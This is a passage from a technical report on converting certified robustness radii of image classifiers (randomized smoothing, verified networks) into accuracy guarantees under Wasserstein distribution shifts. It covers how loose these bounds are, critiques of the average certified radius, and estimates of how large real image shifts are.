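The guarantees in different rows cover different families of shifts, so a higher percentage doesn't mean a more robust classifier. Raising k beyond 1.5 shrinks the family without improving the accuracy.

Limiting the average rotation and the average brightness change separately avoids the choice. If images rotate by ε₁ degrees on average, at most a fraction ε₁/30 can rotate by more than 30°. If their brightness changes by ε₂ points on average, at most a fraction ε₂/20 can change by more than 20 points. All other images stay within the certificate, so accuracy is at least 61.4% − ε₁/30 − ε₂/20. For averages of 5° and 2 points, this lower bound is 34.7%.

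A user can also limit the brightness change for every image but the rotation only on average, by assigning zero distance to brightness changes of up to 20 points and infinite distance to larger ones. *TSS* reports certified accuracies on ImageNet for this brightness range: 26.8% at ±30°, 26.2% at ±35° and 21.8% at ±45°. The staircase gives 23.9% for an average rotation of 1° and 14.5% for 5°, before the 8.4 points of corrections.

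The allowance s for pixel changes is meant for images that aren't exact rotations of an original. With s = 0.05, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops further, from 61.4% to 55.2%. That allowance is slightly too small to cover saving the rotated image in 8 bits, which changes the pixels inside the circle by about 0.054. A tilted camera is a larger problem because it records the scene directly on its own pixel grid instead of interpolating the upright photograph. Its image probably differs from a software rotation by much more than a rounding error, and a guarantee for such a camera would need an s large enough to cover that difference.

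*GSmooth* (2022) criticises *TSS* and the method of Fischer and colleagues for handling only transformations with a simple mathematical structure, and extends smoothing to more complex ones. If its certificates hold for every parameter up to a given size, the conversion can use them in the same way, whether or not the transformation composes.

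## How loose the bound is when many radii are small

A conversion bound of 20% can mean that some small shift would reduce accuracy to 20%, or only that nobody has ruled this out. If the classifier is fragile, its true distances to failure d(x) are small, so the bound is weak but accurate, and only a different classifier will help. If the certified radii r(x) are far below d(x), the bound is loose and better proofs would raise it.

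### Telling the two apart with attacks

If an attack finds a wrong answer at distance u(x) from an input, the distance to the nearest wrong answer lies between r(x) and u(x). As *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out, a failed attack doesn't prove that there are no wrong answers in the region it searched, because it may have missed one.

Running the greedy procedure on the certified radii gives the guarantee. Running it on the attack distances gives the accuracy after an actual shift that moves inputs to the failures the attack found. The worst-case accuracy lies between these two figures.

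For the ten-input list at a shift budget of 0.05, the guarantee was 53.3%. If an attack finds failures at 1.1 times each radius, the upper limit on the guarantee is 54.8%, so the classifier is fragile and better proofs could add at most 1.5 points. If the attack finds failures only at four times each radius, the upper limit is 72.5%. The certificates may then be pessimistic, or the attack may be weak, and only more work on the certificates or the attack can show which.

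*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines the "certification gap" at radius t as the share of correctly classified inputs that have neither a certificate nor a proven attack at t. The curve formula for the conversion bound implies that the guarantee and the accuracy under the attacker's shift differ by at most the average certification gap between 0 and T, where T is the best threshold for the attack distances. The gap at radii beyond T doesn't affect this limit. If each input fails at four times its certified radius, the average gap up to T is 20 points and the actual difference is 19.2.

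Comparing robustness under attack with certified accuracy can show how loose the certificates are only if both measure the same thing. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports robustness under attack up to 30 points above certified accuracy, and attributes the gap to using only 200 noise draws per input. But the gap doesn't measure how loose the certificates are, because the attack limits the ℓ∞ size of changes while the certificates use ℓ2, and the attack results count only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. The attack was also designed against a different model, so it may be weak.

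### How fast the guarantee falls

The laws in this part and the next are derived from the greedy procedure and are not published theorems. They show how much guaranteed accuracy is lost depending on how the radii in a list are distributed.

**Slope.** The adversary always attacks the input with the smallest remaining radius, r. Making a share q of the inputs fail uses qr of the budget, so each unit of budget removes 1/r of accuracy. In the ten-input list, the first 0.001 of budget removes 2 points of accuracy, because the smallest positive radius is 0.05. At a budget of 0.05, the adversary has reached the radius of 0.30, and another 0.001 removes only a third of a point.

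**Radii spread evenly down to zero.** Suppose that a share ct of the inputs has a radius between 0 and t, for every small t. An adversary who makes all inputs with radii up to T fail moves a share cT of them by T/2 on average, which costs cT²/2. Setting this equal to ε gives T = √(2ε/c), and the added error is

cT = √(2cε).

If each input has a fixed budget of ε, the added error is only cε. The square root makes the guarantee fall infinitely steeply at ε = 0, and halving the loss requires cutting the budget to a quarter.

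The CIFAR-10 classifier of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.25 has 16% of its images between radius 0 and 0.25. If the radii are evenly spread over that range, c is 0.64. An average budget of 0.01 then gives a loss of 11.3 points, while a fixed budget of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.64 points. Reducing the average budget to 0.0025 reduces the loss to 5.7 points. These are estimates, since the published curve doesn't show how the radii are spread within that range.

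If no correctly classified input has a radius below some r₀, the added error is at most ε/r₀. This bound grows in proportion to the budget ε rather than its square root, so a small positive minimum radius is valuable even if the other radii stay the same.

**Log-normal radii.** This is the shape that Bosman and colleagues found for most of their conventionally trained networks. Let m be the mean radius of the correctly classified inputs and s the standard deviation of the radii's natural logarithms, called the log-spread here. An adversary who attacks every radius below T causes an error share of Φ(z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which ln T exceeds the average logarithm. For a log-normal distribution, the cost of doing so is mΦ(z − s). Setting the cost equal to ε gives

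added error = Φ(s + Φ⁻¹(ε/m)).

This is a share of the correctly classified inputs. If their share of all inputs is a, a user should replace ε with ε/a and multiply the result by a. For a budget of one tenth of the mean radius, the formula gives:

| Log-spread s | Error under an average budget of m/10 | Error under a fixed budget of m/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 21.7% | below 0.01% |
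| 1 | 38.9% | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 58.6% | 21.6% |

All four rows have the same mean radius. The ratio of the mean to the median is e^(s²/2), where s is the spread, so a reader can estimate s if a paper reports both. At s = 1, the mean is 1.65 times the median. The estimate of s is less reliable when the radii fit a log-normal distribution poorly.

### When the radii are too small by a constant factor

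If every certified radius is the true distance divided by k, the calculation lets the adversary cause each failure with 1/k of the budget it actually requires. The bound at a budget of ε therefore equals the exact worst case at a budget of kε. When radii are spread evenly near zero, this makes the added error √k times too large. For log-normal distances with s = 1 and a budget of one tenth of the true mean, the true worst-case error is 38.9%, but the bound is 56.3% if k = 2 and about 72% if k = 3.4.

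In practice k varies from input to input. If it never exceeds K, the exact accuracy at ε is at least the bound at ε and at most the bound at ε/K.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, measured such a factor for a smoothed network that predicts a number. Their network estimates the rotation angle of a handwritten digit, and a failure is a change of more than 10° in its estimate. They certified 100 digits and used projected gradient descent to search for the smallest pixel change that causes a failure. For 82 digits, the smallest change found was on average 3.41 times the certified radius, with a median of 3.48. Zhang and Frank left out the other 18, for which the search found no failure within its limit, so the typical ratio for all 100 is higher.

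Two of the 82 digits had an attack distance smaller than the certified radius, in one case only 0.39 times the radius, so their certificates are false. Zhang and Frank attribute these false certificates to sampling error, which their confidence level allows for. Attacks are therefore also useful for checking whether the failure rate that a conversion adds to the error is large enough.

Zhang and Frank consider their factor comparable to the gap for classifiers, which they put at two or more. More direct evidence comes from Cohen and colleagues, whose attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded within twice the certified radius for just over half of the certified images. The median ratio of distance to radius there is therefore at most two. If every distance in the ten-input list were twice its radius, the exact accuracy at a budget of 0.05 would be 63.3%, ten percentage points above the guarantee.

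A weak attack makes the measured ratio larger. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack whose median successful change is more than 10% smaller than that of earlier attacks. That would lower a ratio of 2 to about 1.8, even with the same certificates.

An average ratio can also mislead because the conversion depends on the small radii. The complete verifier of Bosman and colleagues nearly always left a gap of one grid step, 0.002, between the recorded radius and the nearest known failure. For a radius of 0.039, the true distance is then at most 1.05 times as large, but for a radius of 0.001 it can be three times as large. An evenly spaced grid is therefore least precise, in relative terms, for inputs with small radii, which an adversary attacks first. Halving the gap takes one more query per image, and only the images with small radii need it.

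For smoothed classifiers, the ratio of true distance to certified radius near a radius of zero depends instead on how fast Φ⁻¹(p) falls with distance from the image, where p is the top class's probability under noise. The smoothing formula uses the fastest possible rate, 1/σ per unit of distance. If the steepest fall near an image is only a third of that, the true distance is about three times the radius, however small the radius is. More noise draws don't change this.

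If the proof fails for a correctly classified input, the input gets a radius of zero and counts as an error at every shift budget, so no factor k describes it. The verified CIFAR-10 network has 18 such images out of 100, so its guarantee is at least 18 percentage points below its accuracy, however small the shift budget.

### One fragile input in the concave certificate

Some bounds are much more sensitive to small radii than the conversion is. The concave certificate of Chu limits the added error to min(1, ε/d_min), where d_min is the smallest distance to failure among the correctly classified inputs. Chu's lower bound, which gives each input the same budget, is the average of min(1, ε/d) over the correctly classified inputs, with zeros for the rest. Treating the radii of the ten-input list as exact distances gives these total errors:

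| Shift budget ε | Chu's lower bound | Exact worst case | Chu's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.01 | 14.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| 0.02 | 19.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | 34.1% | 46.7% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 48.3% | 60.0% | 100% |

The upper bound is exact as long as the adversary is perturbing only the input with the smallest certified radius. Beyond that point, it is calculated as if every other input had the same radius.

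The problem gets worse with a larger test set. Suppose one of 10,000 images has a distance to failure of 0.001 and the other 9,999 have 0.5. At a budget of 0.001, Chu's upper bound on the added error is 100%. The greedy procedure uses very little of the budget on the first image and the rest to make about 20 others fail, so the exact added error is 0.21%.

Chu also uses the two bounds to test whether error stays below a chosen limit for every shift within the budget. With a limit of 30%, the upper bound shows that the ten-input list passes for budgets up to 0.01, and the lower bound shows that it fails above about 0.041. The exact cutoff is 0.015. A user with only the two bounds would have no answer between 0.01 and about 0.041, a range that includes most budgets of interest.

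For a real network, certified radii can replace the distances in the upper bound but not in the lower bound, because a radius that is too small would overstate what an adversary can do. The lower bound stays valid with attack distances, but the greedy procedure gives a result at least as strong from the same distances.

### Why the average radius is a poor summary

Research on smoothing often ranks classifiers by their average certified radius, which counts misclassified inputs as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues argue that the field should stop using it in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024). They examined ten papers that claimed a new best result with a model trained or designed for the paper. Seven based the claim on the average radius alone and did not show better certified accuracy at every radius.

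Sun and colleagues' main theoretical objection is that, given enough noise draws, the average radius can be arbitrarily large for a classifier that always gives the same answer. On a dataset with two equally common classes, this classifier is right half the time. They compare it with one that is always right and has p = 0.9 on every input. With σ = 1, the constant classifier has the larger average radius at 50 draws, the smaller at 100, and the larger again from 200 on.

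The conversion ranks these two classifiers sensibly. With 100,000 draws, the constant classifier has the larger average radius, 1.9 compared with about 1.26. But at a shift budget of 0.1, its accuracy guarantee is 47.4%, while the other classifier's is 92.1%. Its guarantee is higher only at budgets above about 0.95, where both guarantees are at most 25%.

The average also favours inputs that are already safe. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76, although the second change corrects an error. Sun and colleagues found that newer training methods increase the average radius on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but have more inputs with p near zero than plain training on noisy images does.

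To test the explanation, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that puts less weight on difficult images. After a warm-up period, it discards images with low p, shows the network easy images more often, and searches for noise that still makes the network misclassify them. This produced the highest average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tested.

We can use their table of certified accuracies to compare the average radius with the conversion bound. The bounds below use the staircase rule and omit the sampling corrections. Among the earlier methods, CAT-RS has the best average radius.

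| CIFAR-10 classifier | Average radius | Accuracy without shift | Bound at ε = 0.01 | Bound at ε = 0.05 | Bound at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training, σ = 0.25 | 0.486 | 81.3% | 62.7% | 48.4% | 16.4% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 0.564 | 76.6% | 65.1% | 54.2% | 25.6% |
| Plain noise training, σ = 0.5 | 0.562 | 68.7% | 53.6% | 41.7% | 15.4% |
| CAT-RS, σ = 0.5 | 0.757 | 62.3% | 52.8% | 44.0% | 25.0% |
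| Sun and colleagues, σ = 1.0 | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% | 17.4% |

The classifier with the largest average radius has the weakest guarantee at budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. A finer table couldn't change this, because the classifier's accuracy without any shift is below the other four bounds at 0.01. At 0.05, that accuracy is at most 0.3 points above the lowest of them, before subtracting any loss from the shift.

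The conversion counts each radius only up to the threshold T, which is 0.5 to 1.0 for these classifiers at ε = 0.05. Any part of a radius beyond T raises the average radius but not the guarantee.

The newer training methods do better in the table than the criticism suggests. At σ = 0.5, plain training leads CAT-RS at ε = 0.01 by less than the table's coarse spacing can resolve, while CAT-RS leads by almost 10 points at ε = 0.25. Even at a budget of 0.05, it is worth giving up some accuracy to have more images with moderate radii.

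Averaging the radius over only correctly classified images is even worse. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that increasing the noise on CIFAR-10 raises this average from 0.34 to 1.80, while the average over all images peaks at a noise level between 0.5 and 1.0 and then falls. The two differ because the first average leaves out images once the classifier starts getting them wrong.

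Sun and colleagues suggest instead publishing the distribution of p, estimated with many draws. The distribution for the correct class would be enough to compute both the conversion bound and the sharper bound for randomised predictors.

### What limits the guarantee in each case

The cases differ in how much of the weakness a better proof could remove:

| Case | Main limit | Size of the effect |
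|---|---|---|
| Smoothed classifiers | Pessimistic radii and coarse published curves | On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.05, the full list could raise the bound from 41.5% to at most 59% |
| Small verified networks | Fragile networks | All but 61 of 2,301 radii are within one grid step of a known failure |
| Larger verified networks | Queries without an answer | 18 of 35 correctly classified images lost |
| Randomised predictors | Theorem 1 gives every input the worst success probability | The sharper bound adds 0.6 to 7.2 points in the CIFAR-10 example |
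| Colour and hue shifts with flat guarantees | Information that the noise erases | No loss from the shift, but possibly lower accuracy without it |
| Rotations | Missing part of the curve below 30° | At an average of 5°, the full list could raise the bound from 49.6% to at most 65.9% |

For smoothed classifiers and rotations, the bound is loose partly because researchers don't publish their full lists of radii. Publishing them would tighten the bound very little for small verified networks, whose guarantees are low because small changes to every pixel actually cause errors.

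### Raising the bound

Extra verification should go where it can raise the bound most. With n inputs and the current threshold T, raising one radius from r to r′ adds at least

(min(r′, T) − min(r, T))/(nT)

to the guaranteed accuracy. Since no radius can exceed the attack distance u, putting u in place of r′ gives the most that further work on that input could add at this threshold. In the ten-input list, T is 0.30 at a budget of 0.05. If an attack finds a failure at 0.06 for the input with radius 0.05, perfect verification of that input would add only a third of a point. If the nearest known failure for the input with radius 0.15 is at 0.45, verification could add 5 points. The smallest radius is thus a poor target if an attack has already shown that the input is fragile.

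A user can rerun a deterministic verifier on the same input as often as they like. With smoothing, however, each new attempt is another chance of a false certificate, so the user has to divide the allowed failure probability among the attempts. Extra samples also rarely help at small radii. Bounding the runner-up class's probability separately can help more, especially at high noise levels, where the votes are more spread out, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* notes.

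Training can reduce the number of small radii, but because of the square-root law, halving the density of radii near zero lowers the loss by only 29%. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues with σ = 0.25, discarding difficult training images reduced the share of test images with radii between 0 and 0.25 from 14.6% to 11.9% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.2%. The staircase bound at ε = 0.05 rose from 48.4% to 51.5%. Their full method raised it to 54.2% but lowered accuracy without a shift by nearly 5 points. We can't tell from the overall bound whether the discarded images belong to a group that the classifier must not neglect, such as particular faces.

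Training the same network several times with different random seeds may also help. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that networks for handwritten digits can have almost equal accuracy but very different certified robustness, depending on the seed. A user can train several networks and keep the one with the best conversion bound, provided they compute the final guarantee on images they didn't use to choose the network.

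Optimising for the certificate may not give the best protection in practice. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing against attackers who see only the classifier's outputs. The settings that gave high certified robustness were very different from those that stopped the attacks while preserving accuracy.

A randomised predictor's accuracy can't fall by more than about 0.4/σ per unit of budget. The conversion bound falls by 1/T per unit, so the randomised predictor's guarantee falls more slowly when T is below about 2.5σ. If some radii are close to zero, T is always below this level for small enough budgets. Whether this slower fall makes up for the randomised predictor's lower starting accuracy depends on the budget.

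Abstention can remove small radii altogether if a refusal to answer doesn't count as an error. Suppose a smoothed classifier answers only when one class has at least 90% of the noisy votes. For an input with certified radius r, a wrong class starts with at most 1 − p of the votes, and by the argument behind the smoothing formula it can't reach 90% until the input has moved by

r + σΦ⁻¹(0.9).

With σ = 0.25, this adds 0.32 to the radius of every input that the majority vote gets right. In the CIFAR-10 example of Cohen and colleagues, the share of wrong answers at ε = 0.05 is at most 38.6%, compared with 58.5% for the staircase bound without this rule. Cullen and colleagues make a similar distinction for attacks. They call an attack confident only if the altered input has a positive certified radius for the wrong class, since a radius of zero would probably prompt someone to inspect the input.

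Under this rule, the classifier would refuse to answer on many images. Before any shift, it would answer correctly on only about 42% to 61% of the images, and a shift could push many of those below the 90% threshold. The rule therefore suits a system that can pass difficult images to a person, such as a hospital scanner, better than one that must act on every image.

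## How large real shifts are in the units of the bound

A guarantee with a shift budget of ε applies to a new camera or a new season only if the new data lie within a distance ε of the old data. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) requires the budget to be either prescribed in advance or a valid upper confidence bound computed from data. A rough estimate isn't enough, because the guarantee for a given budget doesn't cover a shift even slightly larger than that budget.

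The user must also know what happens to the labels. Gokavarapu and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given input never changes, so a night photograph that brightens enough to count as day is then labeled "day". Their bound can be false under this assumption. A predictor that always answers "night" ignores its input, so the bound allows no increase in its error, but its error rises if some night photographs become day photographs. The bound holds if each image keeps its label as it changes, as in the definition of Kumar and colleagues.

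### Estimating the distance from pairs

If a user has each image from before and after the change, pairing each original with its altered version is one possible transport plan, so the average displacement of the images is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. Kumar and colleagues use this argument to apply their certificate to attacks, and it works equally well for fog or a new lens.

The estimate averages one number per pair, so its precision doesn't depend on the number of pixels. With 1,000 pairs whose displacements have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.016. A strict confidence bound also needs a limit on the largest possible displacement, since a sample may not include a rare image that moved very far.

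For a uniform change in brightness, the paired estimate is exact. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, if a function of an image changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the difference between its averages on the old and new data is a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance. For CIFAR-10 images and ℓ2 distance, √3072 times the average colour value is such a function. Adding 0.1 to every value raises it by 5.5, which is also the average displacement, so no other transport plan has a smaller average displacement.

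Pairs also provide more information than their average displacement. If all but a share ρ of the images move by less than η, accuracy is at least A(η) − ρ. The smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 61% at radius 0.25. If 95% of images move by less than 0.25, its accuracy is at least 56%, however far the other 5% move. A user who knew only that the average displacement was 0.10 could guarantee only 31.5% from the published curve.

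Pairs are easy to obtain if a program made the change or if two scanners can read the same page. But nobody can photograph the same moment on a street in both summer and winter. Even with two cameras side by side, a slight difference in aim can produce a large ℓ2 displacement between almost identical pictures. The bound is still valid in that case, but it is far too large to be useful.

### Why unpaired samples don't give a usable budget

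Without pairs, the obvious method is to compute the Wasserstein distance between a sample of old images and a sample of new ones. In high dimensions, the result mostly reflects how thinly the samples cover the distribution. Suppose images consisted of independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each of 3,072 values. Two such images are almost always about 15.7 apart, so the distance between two samples of 10,000 images would be about 15, although both samples come from the same distribution and the true distance is zero. The error is smaller for real images because they have much more structure than noise, but the samples still cover the distribution too thinly to eliminate it.

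*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) traces the problem to the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the data, which grows in proportion to r^(−d) in d dimensions. A better estimator doesn't help in the worst case. According to *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (2019), estimating the distance between two distributions is essentially as hard as estimating a whole distribution. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives a matching limit for estimating a whole distribution, showing that every estimator has an error of at least order n^(−1/d) for some distribution.

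Some related distances are easier to estimate, but they can't replace the one in the certificate. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both distributions onto random directions and averages the resulting one-dimensional distances. Its estimates converge at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension, as *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) notes. However, the brightness change above, with a true distance of 5.5, has a sliced distance of only 0.08. A user who compared that figure with a budget of 0.10 would wrongly conclude that the guarantee covers the change. The paper's own method removes part of the bias from the ordinary estimate to obtain bounds that are valid on average, but a certificate needs a bound that holds with known confidence for the samples at hand.

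Unpaired samples can still show that a shift is too large for a budget. If the average colour value of new CIFAR-10-sized images differs by 0.01 from that of the old ones, the distance is at least 0.55, so no smaller budget covers the shift. This check is imprecise at the scale of the budgets in the earlier examples. If the images' average values have a standard deviation of 0.15, the lower bound estimated from two samples of 10,000 images each has a standard error of 0.12.

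### The size of common changes

The table shows how far some simple changes move an image if they affect every image in the dataset, ignoring values that would leave the 0-to-1 range. The last two columns give the largest loss of accuracy that the Gaussian certificate for randomised predictors allows at that distance.

| Change | ℓ2 distance | Largest loss, σ = 0.5 | Largest loss, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
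| CIFAR-10, rounding to 8 bits | 0.06 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, one step out of 255 in every value | 0.22 | 17.2 points | 8.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, pixel noise with standard deviation 0.04 | 2.2 | 97.3 points | 73.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, brightness raised by 0.1 | 5.5 | 100 points | 99.4 points |
| ImageNet, pixel noise with standard deviation 0.04 | 15.5 | 100 points | 100 points |
| ImageNet, brightness raised by 0.1 | 38.7 | 100 points | 100 points |

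Noise of 0.04 is about ten steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, but it removes almost all of the guarantee at σ = 0.5. The budget of 0.05 in many of the earlier examples is smaller than the error from rounding an image to 8 bits. The same visible change produces a distance seven times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of colour values.

Adding more noise to the predictor doesn't solve this, because no network could recognise anything through the amount required. To keep the allowed loss at 20 points, σ must be about twice the budget, which is 4.4 for the noisy CIFAR-10 images and 76 for the brighter ImageNet images, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

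A budget on the average change can also cover large but rare changes. Brightening one CIFAR-10 image in a hundred by 0.1 is a shift of only 0.055. But a user who knows that 1% of the images changed can count them all as errors and bound the accuracy loss at one point, while the certificate with σ = 0.25 allows a loss of 8.8 points.

The ImageNet change has a size of only 0.1 when measured in brightness instead of pixels. Li and colleagues report a model with certified accuracy of 70.4% for brightness changes of up to 0.4 and 70.0% for up to 0.5. Under the staircase rule, these figures give an accuracy guarantee of 50.3% for an average change of 0.1, before sampling corrections, whereas the same change measured in pixel distance leaves no guarantee.

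This works when only an image's brightness changes, but not for nightfall, which also changes the shadows and sensor noise and therefore has an infinite transformation distance.

### Distances learned from data

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the family of changes from pairs of images instead of specifying it by hand. They train a generator that takes an image and a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and returns an altered image. The code's length as a vector serves as the distance. They trained one generator on 12 severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, including blur and weather effects, and another on photographs of a thousand real scenes under 25 lighting conditions each.

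For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, a quarter of the codes were shorter than 2.7, half shorter than 3.9, and three quarters shorter than 10.2. The average length is therefore at least 4.2, which indicates the budget a guarantee would need. Attacks using codes of length up to 10.2 reduced a standard network's accuracy to 10.1%, while a network trained against such attacks kept 55.6%. These figures are encouraging, but they come from attacks and aren't certified.

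The conversion bound can use this distance because it only needs a measure of how much an original image was altered. However, the generator reproduces real altered images only approximately, with an average error of 0.005 for the corruptions and 0.006 for the lighting. If the 0.005 is a mean squared error per colour value, which Wong and Kolter give as an example of a suitable measure, the typical gap is about 3.9 in ℓ2 distance. That is larger than the displacement that the pixel noise in the table causes. The guarantee therefore covers the generator's images but not the real altered images.

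Wong and Kolter also apply randomised smoothing to the latent code. When only the altered image is available, such a certificate holds only if the generator is additively composable. Colour shifts have this property, but training a generator on pairs doesn't ensure it.

Another option is to measure distance between the features a network computes just before its last layer. The derivation of the conversion bound allows this, and the radii are easy to compute. If the last layer is linear, the distance to failure in feature space is the smallest value, over all rival classes, of the score gap divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Every real image has features, so the distance between two images with the same label is never infinite. The guarantee still holds if the user measures the shift in the same features, preferably from pairs. But it no longer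 limits the damage from small pixel changes, because an attacker may be able to move the features a long way with an invisible change to the image.

### From features to a single score

Unpaired estimation becomes easy once each image is reduced to one number, and researchers on conformal prediction often reduce images this way. A typical score is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) shows that a guarantee carries over from data to scores if the score changes by at most k per unit of distance in the data. A user then multiplies the distance budget by k. For ordinary deep networks, the known upper bounds on k are extremely large. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 keeps k at about 0.8 for the success probability, but for pixel noise that moves images by 2.2, the bound still allows the score to change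 by about 1.8, which is more than its whole range.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set the budget directly in score units. They calibrated their label sets on 1,000 clean ImageNet images and tested them on 49,000 images with added noise, motion blur or fog, at five levels of severity. In their main comparison, the budget allowed most scores to move by up to 0.002 and 2% to move by any amount. The sets were meant to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. Uncorrected sets missed this target and got worse as severity increased, while corrected sets did better and met it at low severity. One method's advantage came partly from sets that contained every label.

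The corrections lost their guarantee at high severity because the corruption exceeded the chosen budget. This is consistent with the theorem, but it shows the weakness of setting a budget by hand. Measuring the shift in these scores would require the correct labels of the new images, and a user who has those labels can measure accuracy directly.

In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the distance instead. They bound the loss of coverage by a Wasserstein distance and separate the effect of changed inputs from that of a changed relation between inputs and labels. They then reweight the data and train a representation that reduces the bound. The improvement applies only to the retrained model and its label sets, so it doesn't extend an accuracy certificate for the original network.

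### Learning the budget from past shifts

Guo uses the same distance but learns the budget, which is the largest shift the bound allows for. Guo uses a model to predict how far the true distribution will be from a forecast of it, then corrects the prediction by comparing it with past cases. A simple version for a classifier would record the distance for each of 19 past camera replacements. If the next replacement is exchangeable with those 19, meaning that every order of the 20 distances is equally likely, its distance will be at most the largest past distance with a probability of at least 95%.

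The accuracy guarantee becomes weaker, since it may fail for about one replacement in 20. The user also needs a valid upper bound on each past distance, which again requires pairs. Exchangeability is doubtful for changes that follow a trend or the seasons. Guo tested the method on stock-keeping and investment problems, not images. Calibration was reliable in controlled settings but didn't consistently produce smaller budgets or better decisions.

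### Using a certificate without measuring the shift

Sometimes the budget is known by design. For example, if a storage format changes no colour value by more than one step out of 255, no CIFAR-10 image moves further than 0.22. Because this limit applies to every image, the user can rely on certified accuracy at a fixed radius, which is at least 61% for the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25.

The certificate covers any shift within the budget, whatever its cause, even if the new data share no images with the old. The shift could come from an attacker, a faulty sensor, a change in the weather, or an untested combination of these.

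Guarantees based on the Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same inputs, have nearly the opposite strengths. In *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) use it to cover changes in the mix of classes for any model, even at ImageNet scale. But the distance is 1, its maximum, when the old and new data don't overlap, and Weber and colleagues call estimating it from data "largely an open problem".

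Certificates can also help a user choose between models when the size of the shift is unknown. If one model has the higher guarantee at every budget, the user can choose it without knowing the budget. If the guarantees cross at some budget, the user needs only a rough idea of whether the shift is smaller or larger than that. For the two verified digit networks, the converted bounds cross between ℓ∞ budgets of 0.005 and 0.01. However, a model can have the lower guarantee only because its robustness is harder to prove.

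There is some evidence that models built for certification also do better on shifts outside the certified family. Li and colleagues found that their models were more accurate than standard ones on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two standard collections of corrupted images. No certificate covers those results, but they concern the kind of shift that a user is more likely to meet.
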